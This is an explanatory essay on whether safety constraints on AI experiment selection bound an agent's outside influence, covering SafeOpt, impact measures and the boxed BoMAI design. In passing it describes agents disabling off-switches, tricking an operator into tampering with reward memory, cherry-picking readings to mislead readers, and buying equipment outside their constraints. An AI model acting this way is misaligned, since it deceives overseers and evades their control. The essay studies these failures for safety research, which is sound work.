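# Whether constraints on experiment choice can bound an agent's influence on the wider world

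## Choosing experiments under limits, and the question about influence

Experiment selection means using a rule to choose the next experiment. An experimenter lists the settings she controls, written x, such as the dose of a drug, the temperature of a furnace or the sample to measure. She also states what she wants to find out and defines a score for how much each x would help. The rule picks the x with the best score. Statisticians have worked on such rules since at least the 1950s, and software can now apply them with little supervision. In a self-driving laboratory, software selects the experiments and automated equipment runs them.

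Experiments can also do damage, as when a reactor bursts or a patient reacts badly to a dose. Designers therefore add safety constraints, each of which requires a named quantity, such as pressure, to stay within a limit in every experiment run. The effects of these constraints inside the experiment are fairly clear, but it is less clear how they affect an agent's influence on the wider world. The agent here is an AI system that selects experiments, and its influence is the difference its choices make to things outside the experiment. That influence can be physical, as with fumes, or it can come through what people do with the results. One argument is that limits on experiment choice do not bound this influence. The opposing view is that they come close enough to bounding it in a narrow domain with few adjustable variables and known, measured routes to outside effects.

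### How a rule chooses an experiment

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the working cycle of a self-driving laboratory. Starting from a model of current knowledge, the software selects an experiment and translates it into a protocol. The equipment carries out the protocol, and the software analyses the data, updates the model and begins again. This approach is attractive because it reduces the number of experiments needed. King gives the example of BATCHIE, a method for designing screens of drug combinations, which produced useful predictions in a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines after observing about 4 percent of the possible experiments.

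A rule of this kind needs a precise score, and the usual one goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of information and had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain, and it is one bit when two answers are equally likely. The score of an experiment is then its expected information gain:

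EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y, x) ]

Here θ is the unknown, y is the result, and E is the probability-weighted average over the results that the model predicts for settings x. Expected information gain is how much an experiment is predicted to reduce uncertainty about the unknown, on average. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call it the most common objective in their field and typically the best-performing one. It is still widely used, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

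In an invented example, a chemist wants to know whether a catalyst is active. She thinks the odds are even, so she starts with one bit of uncertainty. She can test it at three temperatures. Hotter tests give clearer readings but raise the pressure, which must not exceed 8 bar.

| Temperature | Chance that the reading is correct | Expected information gain | Predicted pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60% | 0.03 bit | 4 bar |
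| 80 °C | 80% | 0.28 bit | 6 bar |
| 100 °C | 90% | 0.53 bit | 9 bar |

The hottest test, at 100 °C, would leave the chemist 90 percent sure of the answer whichever reading came back. Her uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bit. The rule would pick this test without the constraint, but with it the rule picks 80 °C. If the reading at 80 °C is "active", her probability that the catalyst works rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the next round starts from there. Repeating the 80 °C test would then bring only 0.18 bit, because she has less left to learn.

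Expected information gain measures only learning. Two equally informative tests get equal scores, even if one releases pollutants. Such consequences affect the choice only if someone adds a constraint or changes the score. King favours a score that includes safety and environmental risk alongside time and money, so that environmental effects are no longer "invisible externalities". That would help with the risks the designer has listed, but it leaves open what happens with any others.

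### What a Gaussian process supplies

In the chemist's table, the pressures were already known. Usually the experimenter has to learn them too, while staying within the limit. The common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of an unknown function at every setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near settings she has already tried and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a formula that specifies how similar the designer expects the results at neighbouring settings to be.

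The uncertainty shows where an experiment would be most informative, and together with the prediction it allows a cautious check against the limit. Suppose the pressure limit is 10, and a setting passes only if the prediction plus two standard deviations is below that. If the model predicts 7 with a standard deviation of 1, the total is 9 and the setting passes. A setting with a prediction of 8.5 and the same standard deviation fails because the total is 10.5, even though the prediction itself is under the limit. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies a margin of this size, which corresponds to a required probability of safety of 0.977 at each point.

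The settings that pass make up the safe set, which tends to grow as results reduce the uncertainty. Safe Bayesian optimization chooses experiments one after another in this way, and SafeOpt is its standard algorithm. The method needs a safe starting point. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), for example, the search begins from one setting already known to be safe and picks the experiments that reveal most about the safety of settings outside the current safe set.

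*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an industrial example, a simulation of three connected water tanks with adjustable outlet valves. The controller had to collect informative data about the tanks while keeping every water level between 45 and 87 percent. Without the safety layer, one tank fell to 44.8 percent. The full method had no violations over five rounds, about 2,000 seconds in total.

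The same experiments show that the uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. On a simpler test system, Tonini and colleagues compared several kernels. With a popular smooth kernel, bands that should have contained 95 percent of the test points contained 34 percent. With a kernel that happened to match the true function, the bands contained all of them. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that the safe set becomes too large when a Gaussian process underestimates the uncertainty. This can happen even for a quantity the designer remembered to include.

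### A reactor with one effect left out

An invented reactor has two settings, a and b, each of which can be any value from 0 to 10. An AI system chooses experiments to learn how the reactor's yield depends on the settings. The pressure equals a + b, and the designer requires a + b ≤ 10 in every run. The reactor also emits an amount b² through its exhaust, but the designer sets no explicit limit on this emission. For example, at a = 3 and b = 4, the pressure is 7 and the emission is 16.

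In this example, pressure is a modeled quantity, which means the designer measures or predicts it and has included it in a constraint. The emission is an omitted effect, a consequence of the experiment that no constraint covers. The example doesn't specify whether the exhaust is steam or poison. The pressure model is perfect, so a bad kernel can't explain any problem with the emission. The numbers are simple enough to work out by hand what the selection rule does and who outside the building is affected.

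### The argument that the limits do not bound influence

The case against relying on constraints has four premises.

1. A constraint limits only the quantities written into it.
2. The search for information tends to push choices to the limit.
3. Omitted effects can be large there.
4. Adding a constraint for each effect discovered does not end the problem.

If all four hold, a system can satisfy every safety constraint in every experiment and still have a large influence on the wider world.

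The premise that a constraint limits only the quantities it covers is true almost by definition, and ordinary practice supports it. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning* describes the typical case, in which a Gaussian process fitted to noisy measurements of a safety-critical quantity models whether that quantity is at a safe value. Nothing else about the experiment is checked. However, a constraint can limit an omitted effect by accident if the effect depends on the quantities it does cover. In the simulated tanks, no constraint names the water that drains into the reservoir, but the outflow depends only on the valve opening and the water level, which both have limits. With the published parameters, each tank can therefore release at most about 0.075 litres a second while its level stays within the band. Whether that limit on the outflow is low enough is a separate question.

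A result from statistics supports the claim that the search pushes choices to the limit. In linear regression, where the experimenter fits a straight line or plane to the results, the expected information gain about the coefficients is always highest at the extremes of the inputs. Rainforth and colleagues give this example and add that it holds whatever the experimenter believed beforehand. Their concern is that a rule which never tests the middle of the range will never reveal that the line is really a curve, but the result applies equally to the argument about influence. It doesn't show that every model behaves this way, so the premise says "tends to".

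Rainforth and colleagues point out that a Bayesian method tracks uncertainty within its model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right. An effect with no variable in the model therefore has no predicted size and no error bar, and the selection rule makes no allowance for it. Simulating the experiment beforehand does not fix this because, as King puts it, a simulation cannot reveal phenomena absent from the model. The omitted effect is not necessarily large. In the reactor, it could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on b.

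The last premise addresses the obvious reply, which is to add a limit on b². The search might then move to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like the forbidden one among those the new rule doesn't cover. Whether that happens must depend on how many other ways there are to affect the outside world, and on whether anyone can list them.

The argument combines work from statistics and AI safety. Its statistical part, about extremes and about models that cannot account for what they leave out, rests on Rainforth and colleagues, who make no claim about an agent's influence on the world. The claims about large omitted effects and the failure of patching come from Stuart Russell, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about optimizing systems in general, not laboratories in particular. Combining the two requires a further inference, because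 a result about powerful optimizers acting in the wider world may not carry over to a program that adjusts two valves.

The premises also support different conclusions. If a constraint limits only what is written into it, the constraint alone cannot guarantee a bound on the effects it omits. That premise is enough to rule out a guarantee, but the claims about limits and large effects are needed to show that trouble is likely as well as possible. The claim about patching is needed to show that the trouble will persist even if a competent engineer tries to fix it.

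### Why a narrow domain may be different

Defenders of constrained selection can accept that a constraint covers only what it specifies and still dispute the rest of the argument. Their best evidence is how laboratories use these systems. King observes that scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one needs to understand the direct scientific context but can ignore politics and most of the rest of the world. He adds that nature does not set out to deceive the experimenter. He also describes a level of "closed-loop autonomy", at which a system selects and runs experiments by itself but humans specify the objective, the available actions and the operational boundaries, so the system cannot, for example, open a valve that nobody connected to it.

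Under those conditions the push towards the limit may be weak or short-lived. A designer can tell the system when to stop exploring. In *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026), the controller must seek out uncertain operating regions only up to a set threshold, and the requirement ends once the controller has enough information to do its main job nearly as well as possible. This restricts how long the search lasts more than where it goes, since experiments before the cut-off can still be run at the limit.

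Omitted effects may also be too small to matter. A bench-top reactor running at the extreme of every setting may still emit less than a nearby kitchen. Or it may be possible to list every effect. If the apparatus has one exhaust, one drain and one power supply, and somebody measures what passes through each, then adding constraints is an ordinary engineering task that can be completed.

This view is also a composite. King's survey contributes to the defence by describing present systems, whose instruments, materials and permitted actions humans have largely fixed in advance. But King does not claim that constraints on experiments bound a system's influence, and much of his survey suggests otherwise. He warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and for hazardous work he wants mandatory human authorisation and physical interlocks that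 operate independently of the software.

The two sides are therefore closer than they first look. They disagree about how often the most informative experiment lies at the limit, how big the unlisted effects are when it does, and whether anyone can finish the list. The answers can vary between laboratories. Once the reactor's owner knows about the exhaust, she can measure b² and cap it. It is much harder to say what to measure when the omitted effect is something a stranger does after reading the results.

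## What it would mean to bound an agent's influence

Testing the premise that a constraint limits only the quantities written into it requires an exact definition of influence. Influence is a difference, so measuring it takes an outside quantity and a baseline to compare it with. Let w be the change in the outside quantity relative to the baseline. The agent's influence on that quantity is the size of the change, |w|, and a bound is a number that |w| cannot exceed whatever the agent chooses.

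When the invented reactor runs at b = 4, it emits b² = 16 units. If the baseline is that the reactor stays off, |w| is 16. If the baseline is that a technician runs it at b = 3 and emits 9 units, |w| is 7. Both figures are correct, so a designer who promises a bound has to specify the baseline.

### When a limit inside the experiment reaches outside

A limit can apply to the settings (b at most 5), to a measured outcome of the experiment (pressure at most 10) or to an effect outside it (emission at most 25). Limits on settings and measured outcomes also bound outside effects under one condition. Let g(x) be the constrained quantity, which may be a setting or an outcome. Suppose that every experiment the agent can run satisfies

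|w| ≤ φ(g(x))

for some function φ that never decreases as g rises. Then a limit g(x) ≤ c guarantees that |w| ≤ φ(c).

The reactor meets this condition with φ(g) = g². Its settings cannot be negative, so b is never more than the pressure, a + b, and the emission, b², is never more than the square of the pressure. The pressure limit of 10 therefore bounds the emission at 100 units, although no constraint includes the emission. This bound adds nothing, because b cannot go above 10 anyway, but a pressure limit of 5 would cap the emission at 25 units. So the premise is too strong as worded, as the capped outflow of the simulated water tanks already suggested.

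The reactor might also have a bypass valve that, at setting d, vents 50d units straight outdoors without changing the pressure. Two runs at the same pressure could then have very different emissions. If d can rise indefinitely, no φ exists, and the pressure limit does not bound emissions. If d cannot exceed 10, emissions are bounded again, but up to 500 units can come through the valve however tight the pressure limit is.

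The two versions of the reactor have the same constraint and differ only in their plumbing, so someone has to establish φ separately by studying the apparatus and its surroundings. This is often feasible for physical effects. A laboratory that holds 10 kilograms of solvent can't release more than that, though the harm depends on where the solvent goes. No such conservation law limits the effects of reports, and a one-line message can lead someone to move any amount of money.

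Limiting an agent's actions is different from limiting its effects. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by their causal impact, from "observation only" to "comprehensive". Its "minor impact" grade covers both agents with few available actions and agents whose actions have little effect. The reactor's controller has few available actions with or without the bypass valve, but whether they have little effect depends on the piping.

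### Measuring impact without a list of effects

Since nobody can list every w, some AI-safety researchers have tried to penalize change in general, using formulas called impact measures. A usable measure has to separate important changes from the rest. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that every action influences every particle in its future light cone, the region that a signal from it could reach. The simplest measure, which counts everything an action affects, would therefore give all actions the same penalty.

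Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u is success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on, say because the starting signal got lost in a wire. To compute R, the designer picks a huge and varied set of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of their values, v, counts as one kind of world. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination:

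R = max over v of | P(v | on) − P(v | off) |

If the only variable were whether a nearby town has a smog alert, and the reactor raised the chance of one from 5 to 6 percent, R would be 0.01. The hope is that with billions of variables, an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities so that unforeseeable effects don't count, such as when an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to decide a close election.

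The formula can miss a large change that is spread over many possible combinations. Suppose the world without the AI could be any of a million equally likely combinations, and the world with it any of a million different ones. Everything has changed, but no single probability has moved by more than one in a million, so R is tiny. Adding up the differences would catch this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula.

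Their own main objection is that there may be no value of μ at which the AI is both active and safe. A designer could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But the first reduction that makes the AI act might also make it dangerous, because even the news that it had done something could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

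A penalty also differs from a constraint because enough task success can outweigh any amount of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by capping u. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty because a strict rule would forbid too much. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state could never make an omelette or run most chemistry experiments, which use up their samples.

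Their measure, relative reachability, asks which situations the agent could still bring about. Let r(s; y) be the reachability of state y from state s. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y, and it falls towards 0 as the journey gets longer. The penalty for being in state s, when the baseline state is s′, is

d = (1/|S|) Σ max( r(s′; y) − r(s; y), 0 )

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states y. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains count as zero.

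Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it down into a corner is quick but permanent, while pushing it to the right takes longer but leaves it movable. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, was at its maximum for either push, so the agent took the short path. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more, because a cornered box puts more states out of reach, so the agent took the longer path.

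The baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. They then used the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt took it off, collected the reward and put it back to break, because a broken vase matched the baseline. A third baseline, "stepwise inaction", avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, it simulates what would follow from each.

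But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction means a crash, so an agent compared with inaction isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if a reactor vents its contents when the controller stops responding, comparing the agent with inaction would make its harmful actions look safer than they are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares the inaction baselines with one that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's baseline is meant for judging performance, but a laboratory could also compare an agent's impact with a human's, such as that of the technician who runs the reactor at b = 3.

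The main objection to relative reachability is that it compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures in general are impractical because they require observable states, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. A laboratory's instruments record much more of what happens inside an experiment than outside it, so an impact measure has the least data about the effects on the wider world that it is supposed to detect.

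Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well it could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

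and the agent maximizes its task reward minus λ · Penalty / Scale, where Scale is typically its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Suppose there are two such goals, with values of 10 and 6 after waiting and 7 and 8 after acting. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, acting costs the agent 0.21 of reward.

The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve nearly everything, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. In five gridworld tests, their full method avoided every side effect, while relative reachability, with its original inaction baseline, failed two and an agent with no penalty failed three. The auxiliary goals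 were random, and five of them were enough in the test with the box. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, including goals the designer forgot.

A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled the off-switch. One step later, the agent that disabled the switch and the one that did nothing were both still running, so their abilities looked similar. An experiment whose consequences arrive months later would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

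The deeper objection is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, rather than other people's. A controller that never uses the river downstream loses no options by polluting it, unless an auxiliary goal happens to involve the river. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes the method so that any scoring function can replace the Q-values, and adjusts λ during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A designer could therefore score other people's interests, but she would have to choose which ones, and the guarantee would cover only those.

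*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post that proposed a related measure, holds that no clever strategy should let an advanced agent cause a kind of change that escapes the measure. None of the formulas above meets that standard. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that even defining low impact poses serious problems. For a laboratory, an impact measure is at best an additional check. It can discourage some effects that nobody listed, but it does not supply the missing φ.

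### Removing the incentive instead

Another approach is to try to make influence useless to the agent, without measuring it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. Their interaction is divided into episodes, and the AI acts to maximize reward in the current episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

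The AI's rewards for an episode are settled before its actions can affect the outside world, so a plan to gain power there would earn it no additional reward. This argument holds only if the room is sealed against every way information can travel and the computer is free from tampering.

The bound also requires the AI to understand its situation, and Cohen and colleagues found a way this could fail. The AI learns models of the world from experience and plans with the most probable one. It could model reward as what the operator enters, or as whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. The two models agree as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, but an AI that believed the second might trick the operator into starting, after he left, a process that altered the number.

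Cohen and colleagues exclude such models by making them improbable from the start. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory to simulate an episode gets a prior probability proportional to βˡ, with β between 0 and 1, so a small β penalizes memory heavily. Tracking the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so models that do it should get lower prior probabilities. From this they prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI plans only with "benign" models from some episode onwards approaches 1. In a benign model, no outside event caused by the AI's actions in an episode affects that episode's reward.

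The theorem rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the models the AI considers include the true description of the world. This makes the design impractical, because simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives takes far too much computation. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers preliminary evidence for the second assumption from ten simulated control tasks. The smallest neural networks that succeeded had widths from 8 to 1,600 units, with the widest in the largest environments. This supports the idea that bigger environments take more memory, but it doesn't test the case the proof needs, in which one environment contains the other. Cohen and colleagues say they have not settled the matter.

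The guarantee is also only asymptotic, meaning that the AI will eventually behave well but may not at first. For the initial period, Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments. They expect the AI to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans.

BoMAI is also relevant to experiment selection because it explores according to expected information gain. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to spend an episode exploring, but a human mentor picks every action in those episodes. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only so much to learn, and the probability of exploring falls towards zero.

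A self-driving laboratory could copy parts of this design by scoring each experiment before anyone outside sees the result and letting people choose the risky ones. It could hardly copy the room, because a working laboratory has exhaust pipes and deliveries. Even a perfect room would not bound the AI's influence, because the operator leaves with an answer and may act on it. Cohen and colleagues show, on their assumptions, that the AI eventually has no reason to steer what the operator does outside, but they set no limit on how much those actions matter.

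### Results that change what people do

Suppose the chemist from the earlier example tests her catalyst at 80 °C, within the pressure limit, and nothing leaks. Further tests confirm that the catalyst works, she publishes, and manufacturers around the world rebuild their plants. Every experiment was harmless, but her influence is huge if nobody else would have tried the catalyst. It is small if a rival was about to publish the same finding. Her published report bypasses the pressure limit, as the reactor's extra valve did.

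Limiting the amount of information doesn't limit its effect. Readers of a one-bit report can react in only two ways, but one may be to do nothing and the other to rebuild an industry. The test's expected gain of 0.28 bit doesn't indicate what the lesson is worth to others either.

Most of the impact measures would impose little or no penalty in this case. Relative reachability imposes none if the discovery leaves every earlier possibility open, and attainable utility preservation imposes little if the agent's own abilities hardly change. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty would be large, perhaps so large that the AI would report nothing, so they suggest exempting the AI's message. They call this an "unsafe output channel" because the exemption confines the risk to the message without reducing it. Alternatively, they suggest exempting success. If an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks,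 the designer can compare the resulting future with one in which a random pick happened to do equally well. For the catalyst, the comparison would be with a future in which a chemist found it by luck, so the penalty would apply only to differences other than the transformed industry.

Even a correct answer may work in an unintended way. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, each supplying one coordinate. In a reply to Armstrong's forum post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Kosoy argued that this is safe if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate could exploit some mechanism that nobody intended. An AI that chooses experiments is in that position because its job is to find out what people don't yet know.

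Many people would not want to bound the catalyst's influence at all, since the finding is true and useful. They want to limit only harmful influence, and deciding which influence is harmful requires a view about what is good. In a 2021 interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful while staying neutral about human values.

The case is different when someone selects results to sway readers. Suppose the catalyst is inactive and an agent tests it 20 times at 80 °C, obeying the pressure limit each time. Each reading has an 80 percent chance of being right, so about four will wrongly come out as "active". If the agent reports only those four genuine readings, a reader who began with even odds and takes them for the whole record will be 99.6 percent sure that the catalyst works. The full record, with 4 active readings and 16 inactive,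 would put the odds at about 17 million to one against.

An agent rewarded for expected information gain has no reason to do this, because its score depends on its own learning. The incentive appears when the score depends on approval. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correctness. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the faults and try again, for instance by asking the AI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. That is reasonable for answers someone can check easily, but less so for a drug trial. Requiring the laboratory to publish every reading would prevent the trick with the catalyst, but it wouldn't stop an agent from slanting the record by choosing which questions to test.

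### Effects that add up

A limit on each experiment still lets the total grow with the number of experiments. If every run emits at most φ(c), then T runs emit at most T · φ(c). With a cap of 16 units per run, a thousand runs can emit 16,000 units without any run exceeding the cap.

Whether that matters depends on how fast the surroundings clear the emission. If half of the accumulated emission disappears between runs, the level never exceeds 32 units, however many runs there are. If only 1 percent disappears, the level climbs towards 1,600. So the cap per run can bound the cumulative effect when removal is fast, and a designer who knows the removal rate can calculate the bound. When removal is slow or unknown, she needs a budget for the running total. That budget is still an ordinary constraint, but it limits a quantity that can't be determined from any single experiment.

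Limiting one laboratory's influence doesn't limit the combined influence of several. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none of them does alone. Their plan for moving an asteroid relies on this effect. Two AIs each supply one coordinate, which is useless without the other, so each counts as low-impact on the assumption that the other is switched off. Together they move the asteroid. To prevent unwanted combinations, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's outputs, but they call this a patch for one issue, with no proof that there aren't others.

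### Equipment bought between experiments

The condition |w| ≤ φ(g(x)) covers every experiment the agent can run, but a purchase can change which experiments those are. Suppose the agent controlling the original reactor, which had no bypass valve, is allowed to order parts and buys a pump with its own vent. The pressure limit still holds in every run, but the designer worked out φ for a machine with one exhaust, and it now has two. Buying the pump broke no constraint, because the constraints apply only to experiments.

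Relative reachability would not penalize the purchase if it only adds to what the agent can do. Attainable utility preservation would, since it counts gains in ability as well as losses. But it might not penalize the agent for having a contractor buy and operate a pump, because the agent's own abilities would hardly change. In Cohen and colleagues' room, new equipment could arrive only between episodes, too late to raise the reward of the episode in which the AI asked for it.

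Ordinary experiment selection has a weaker form of the same protection. Equipment that will arrive later adds nothing to the score when the selection rule considers only the next experiment, but if the rule covers many experiments ahead, buying a better pump may score higher than any test the laboratory could run today. A laboratory that allows such purchases needs to check orders as well as experiments, and to work out φ again before the new pump runs.

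## What safe Bayesian optimization guarantees

Even if the designer knows φ, the bound on outside effects holds only in runs where the constrained quantity stays within its limit. Safe Bayesian optimization is meant to keep the quantity within that limit while the experimenter is still learning how the quantity depends on the settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm and proved that, under certain assumptions, it keeps to the limit with high probability.

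### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

Let f(x) be a quantity that must stay at or above a threshold h. An upper limit fits this form after a change of sign. For example, if pressure must not exceed 10, f is 10 minus the pressure and h is 0.

The algorithm works through a finite list of possible settings, beginning with at least one that the designer already knows to be safe. After each experiment, a Gaussian process supplies a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting on the list, and SafeOpt turns them into a lower and an upper bound:

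ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)  and  u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The multiplier β controls how conservative the bounds are. If a later interval differs from an earlier one, SafeOpt keeps only their overlap, so the lower bound at a setting never falls.

To get from settings it has tried to settings it hasn't, the algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is a cap on how fast the function changes. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings, f can differ between them by at most L · d(x, x′). SafeOpt therefore certifies a new setting x′ as safe when some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

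ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and x increases from 0 in steps of 0.1. An experiment at x = 0 gives a lower bound of 1. The function can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it can't drop below 0 within a distance of 0.5, and every setting up to 0.5 joins the safe set. An experiment at x = 0.5 then gives a lower bound of 0.6, which extends the safe set by another 0.3, to 0.8. The steps get shorter as the lower bound approaches the threshold, so if the lower bound at 0.8 were 0.2, the next step would be only 0.1.

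This procedure can't jump over an unsafe gap. If f dips below 0 between x = 1 and x = 1.5 and recovers afterwards, SafeOpt never reaches the good settings on the far side, because certifying one of them would mean certifying the unsafe settings in between. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result with the best setting that anyone could safely reach from the starting point using the same information, which may be worse than the best setting overall.

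### Which safe setting it tries next

In the original version of SafeOpt, f is also the function to be maximized. The algorithm looks for two kinds of settings in its current safe set. Possible maximizers are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so they could still be the best. Expanders are settings where a good enough result would certify at least one new setting as safe. SafeOpt then tries the setting of either kind with the widest interval between ℓ and u.

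In the worked case, suppose that after the first experiment the interval is 1 to 1.1 at x = 0 and 0.1 to 1.4 at x = 0.5. The setting at 0.5 is a possible maximizer because its upper bound of 1.4 is above the best lower bound of 1. It is also an expander because a value of 1.4 would extend the safe set by 0.7. The setting at 0 is not an expander because even a value of 1.1 would certify settings only up to 0.55, and the next one on the list is 0.6. If no other interval is wider, SafeOpt tries 0.5, and the result narrows the interval there to between 0.6 and 0.9. That setting can no longer be the best, but it is still an expander because a value of 0.9 would certify x = 0.9, which is beyond the current end of the safe set at 0.8.

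Sui and colleagues needed expanders because an algorithm that looked only for high values could get stuck. In their simulations, a simpler rule that picked the most promising safe setting sometimes left poor settings just above the threshold untested, even though testing them would have led to better ones. Expanders therefore tend to draw experiments towards the edge of the safe set, which also matters for systems that seek information for its own sake.

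Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on a public collection of film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5, and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. A standard algorithm with no safety rule recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth attempt. Across the whole test, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

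### The theorem

The theorem assumes that f changes no faster than L and that the starting settings really are safe. The measurement noise must average zero and stay within a known limit. Finally, the designer must know a number B that caps the complexity of f, in a technical sense that turns out to cause most of the trouble. If all this holds and β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

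f(xₜ) ≥ h for every experiment t = 1, 2, 3, …

where xₜ is the setting that the algorithm tries in experiment t. The designer chooses δ, so a value of 0.01 gives at least a 99 percent chance that the run contains no violation. With the same probability, the algorithm also gets within a chosen distance ε of the best value it can safely reach, after a number of experiments that the theorem bounds.

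The proof of safety is short. The required β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies between ℓ and u at every setting and in every round. When it does, a newly certified setting x′ satisfies

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

and so it is safe. The same reasoning applies to the next setting, and the one after that. Apart from a wrong L or an unsafe starting point, the only way to violate the constraint is for the true function to escape its bounds.

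A guarantee for the whole run is much stronger than a guarantee for each experiment. The two-standard-deviation check described earlier would allow each experiment a 2.3 percent chance of a violation. If those chances were independent, a run of 100 experiments would have only about a 10 percent chance of finishing without a violation.

Sui and colleagues deliberately restrict their theorem to problems in which one decision doesn't alter the state that the next decision starts from. An experiment that leaves residue in a reactor or wears out a seal breaks this assumption, because the next experiment then faces a different f. The original algorithm also never withdraws a certificate, so a setting that passed in January would stay in the safe set in June, however worn the seal was by then. An algorithm for changing systems needs some assumption about how quickly they change.

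### Several constraints, and quantities outside the list

Safety and performance are often different things. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that an aggressive robot controller may follow its target closely while overshooting and demanding more from the motors than they allow. Their version of SafeOpt maximizes f while keeping any number of separate quantities above zero:

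maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q

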